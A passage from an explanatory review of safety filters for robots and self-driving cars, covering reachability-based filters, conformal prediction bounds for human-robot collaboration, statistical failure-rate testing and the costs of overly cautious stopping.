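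A safety check needs an accurate model of the robot's dynamics, or it may rely on braking or steering that the robot does not have. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) reports a test in which a professional driver tried to steer a full-size electric car out of a corridor on a closed skidpad. The filter changed the driver's commands 84.1% of the time while the car was moving, and near the edges it often steered the opposite way. The researchers then gave the filter wrong values for the tyres' grip, chosen from a range they expected to be safe, and the car stayed inside the corridor every time. This shows some tolerance for error, but the test did not find the limit of that tolerance and involved no other road users.

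Tian and colleagues assume that the robot always measures both cars' states accurately, which a camera at a workbench does not do. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) includes the camera's errors in the check. Before each short movement, the robot arm also plans an emergency stop. It makes the movement only if the person cannot, before the arm stops, reach the space it will occupy. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

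The safety standard ISO 13855 assumes a person can move at up to 2.0 metres per second in any direction. If the arm needs half a second to stop, it has to allow for a hand moving one metre. Thumm and colleagues instead predict the person's motion and put a sphere around each predicted joint. They size the spheres using conformal prediction, which measures the predictor's errors on recordings kept out of its training and makes the spheres large enough to cover 99.99% of those errors. The resulting regions had a median volume of 0.090 cubic metres, 7.6 times smaller than those based on the standard.

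The smaller regions carry more risk. The researchers simulated 265 billion random placements of a person around the robot, using predictions that had missed the person's true position. The new method had four dangerous failures and the standard's method had none. With 99.999% confidence, the new method's dangerous failure rate is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just under one failure per million hours, and the standard's is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Without the conformal step, the bound was about one failure every 62 hours.

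In the hardware tests, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it. But the failure rate applies only if future movements resemble those in the recordings and the person is in the robot's path for about 2.3 minutes an hour. Thumm and colleagues also left out any recorded movement faster than 2.0 metres per second, so even the standard's worst case depends on a speed limit that a quick hand might exceed. The system has no backup hardware, so a low failure rate would not be enough to certify it.

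*CoCoNav* (2026) argues that the usual assumptions about prediction errors are hard to satisfy in crowds because the accuracy of pedestrian predictions changes with the surrounding scene.

The last problem is computing the safety value. Exact methods work only up to about six continuous state variables, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). Tian and colleagues needed only five for two cars because they tracked the cars' relative positions. Larger problems need neural networks, which can greatly reduce collisions but come without a proof of safety. *ConDR* (2026) tries to make the networks err on the side of caution.

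In the 2026 study, Hu tested the finished filter statistically by running the network from *Deception Game*, with a small extra safety margin, from 20,000 random starting states against a trained adversary. It failed 438 times. If its true failure rate were above 2.66%, there would be less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of so few failures. In 338 of the failures, the car had wrongly ruled out what the person went on to do. Hu therefore trained a second network to detect starting states where this was likely, which excluded about 5% of all starting states. In those cases, the car would hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter. In 20,000 new runs from the remaining states, the filter failed 107 times, which lowers the 2.66% bound to 0.79%.

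The bound still allows up to one failure in 127 encounters, though with an adversary far more hostile than most pedestrians. It covers only that adversary, and a cleverer one could cause failures more often. It also assumes that the filter's actions do not change how the encounters unfold, which is an awkward assumption for a method built on interaction.

### A filter against a live opponent

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested a learned worst-case filter on a four-legged robot playing a game against a person who was trying to beat it. The attacker had to reach a line before time ran out, and the robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The robot played ten trials in each role, against human movements it had not encountered in training.

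As the attacker, the robot reached the line in seven trials and stayed safe in eight. As the defender, it held out in seven and stayed safe in nine. Another robot, trained with a different method, stayed safe in every trial as the defender, but it crossed the field without challenging the human and never won. Together, these results are some of the best evidence so far that a worst-case filter can work at close quarters without making a robot passive. But three safety failures in 20 trials would be far too many on a pavement, even though failures here include falls and leaving the field.

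The planner also has to learn to work with its filter. Wu and colleagues trained their planner with the filter running. In a simulated version of the same game, they added the filter to another robot only after training. Its win rate fell from 68% to 46%, and it was no safer (69%, compared with 70% before). The robot kept proposing actions that the filter had to change. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a similar approach for robots around people. The planner predicts when the filter would intervene and avoids those situations early, which reduces the need for abrupt overrides.

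Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce a robot's performance in such a game, provided that both sides play safely. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. Their own filter is only an approximation, and they do not establish how much its errors matter.

### When more caution does harm

The main argument for worst-case protection is that it covers many modelling errors at once. The pedestrian who avoids puddles, the one who thinks the robot is timid and the one reading her phone all press less than 1.4, so a robot that stays at 0.2 touches none of them, whichever one it has met. Caution is also worthwhile when collisions carry a large penalty. At the crossing, trusting the pedestrian saves the robot about 0.109. If the penalty for a collision is 100 on the same scale, trust is worthwhile only if she presses hard enough to touch the robot in fewer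 than about one crossing in 900, and few robots know a stranger well enough to be sure of that.

The pedestrian also gains from the robot's caution. If she presses 0.667 and the robot drops to 0.2, her cost falls from −0.222 to −0.378, a gain larger than the robot's loss. An argument against caution therefore has to rest mainly on other people and on what happens after the robot stops.

A more serious problem is that a filter that prepares for one person may make the robot brake in front of another or swerve into them. Hu and colleagues extend their method to several road users by considering them in pairs, but an action that is safe for the cyclist ahead may be unsafe for the motorcyclist behind, as in the hard-braking crashes that led to a Zoox recall. Adding the motorcyclist as another adversary can bring back the freezing robot problem, in which the robot has no safe action.

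Stopping is also safer in some places than in others. The safety proof for one of the filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* relies partly on the simulated car always being safe once it has stopped. That is roughly true of a robot arm at a workbench, where a needless stop mostly wastes time, so it makes sense for the filter to assume the worst case of what people might do. But a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it. On the road, a filter needs to assume a narrower range of likely behavior, and the robot has to keep checking whether that range still fits the people around it.
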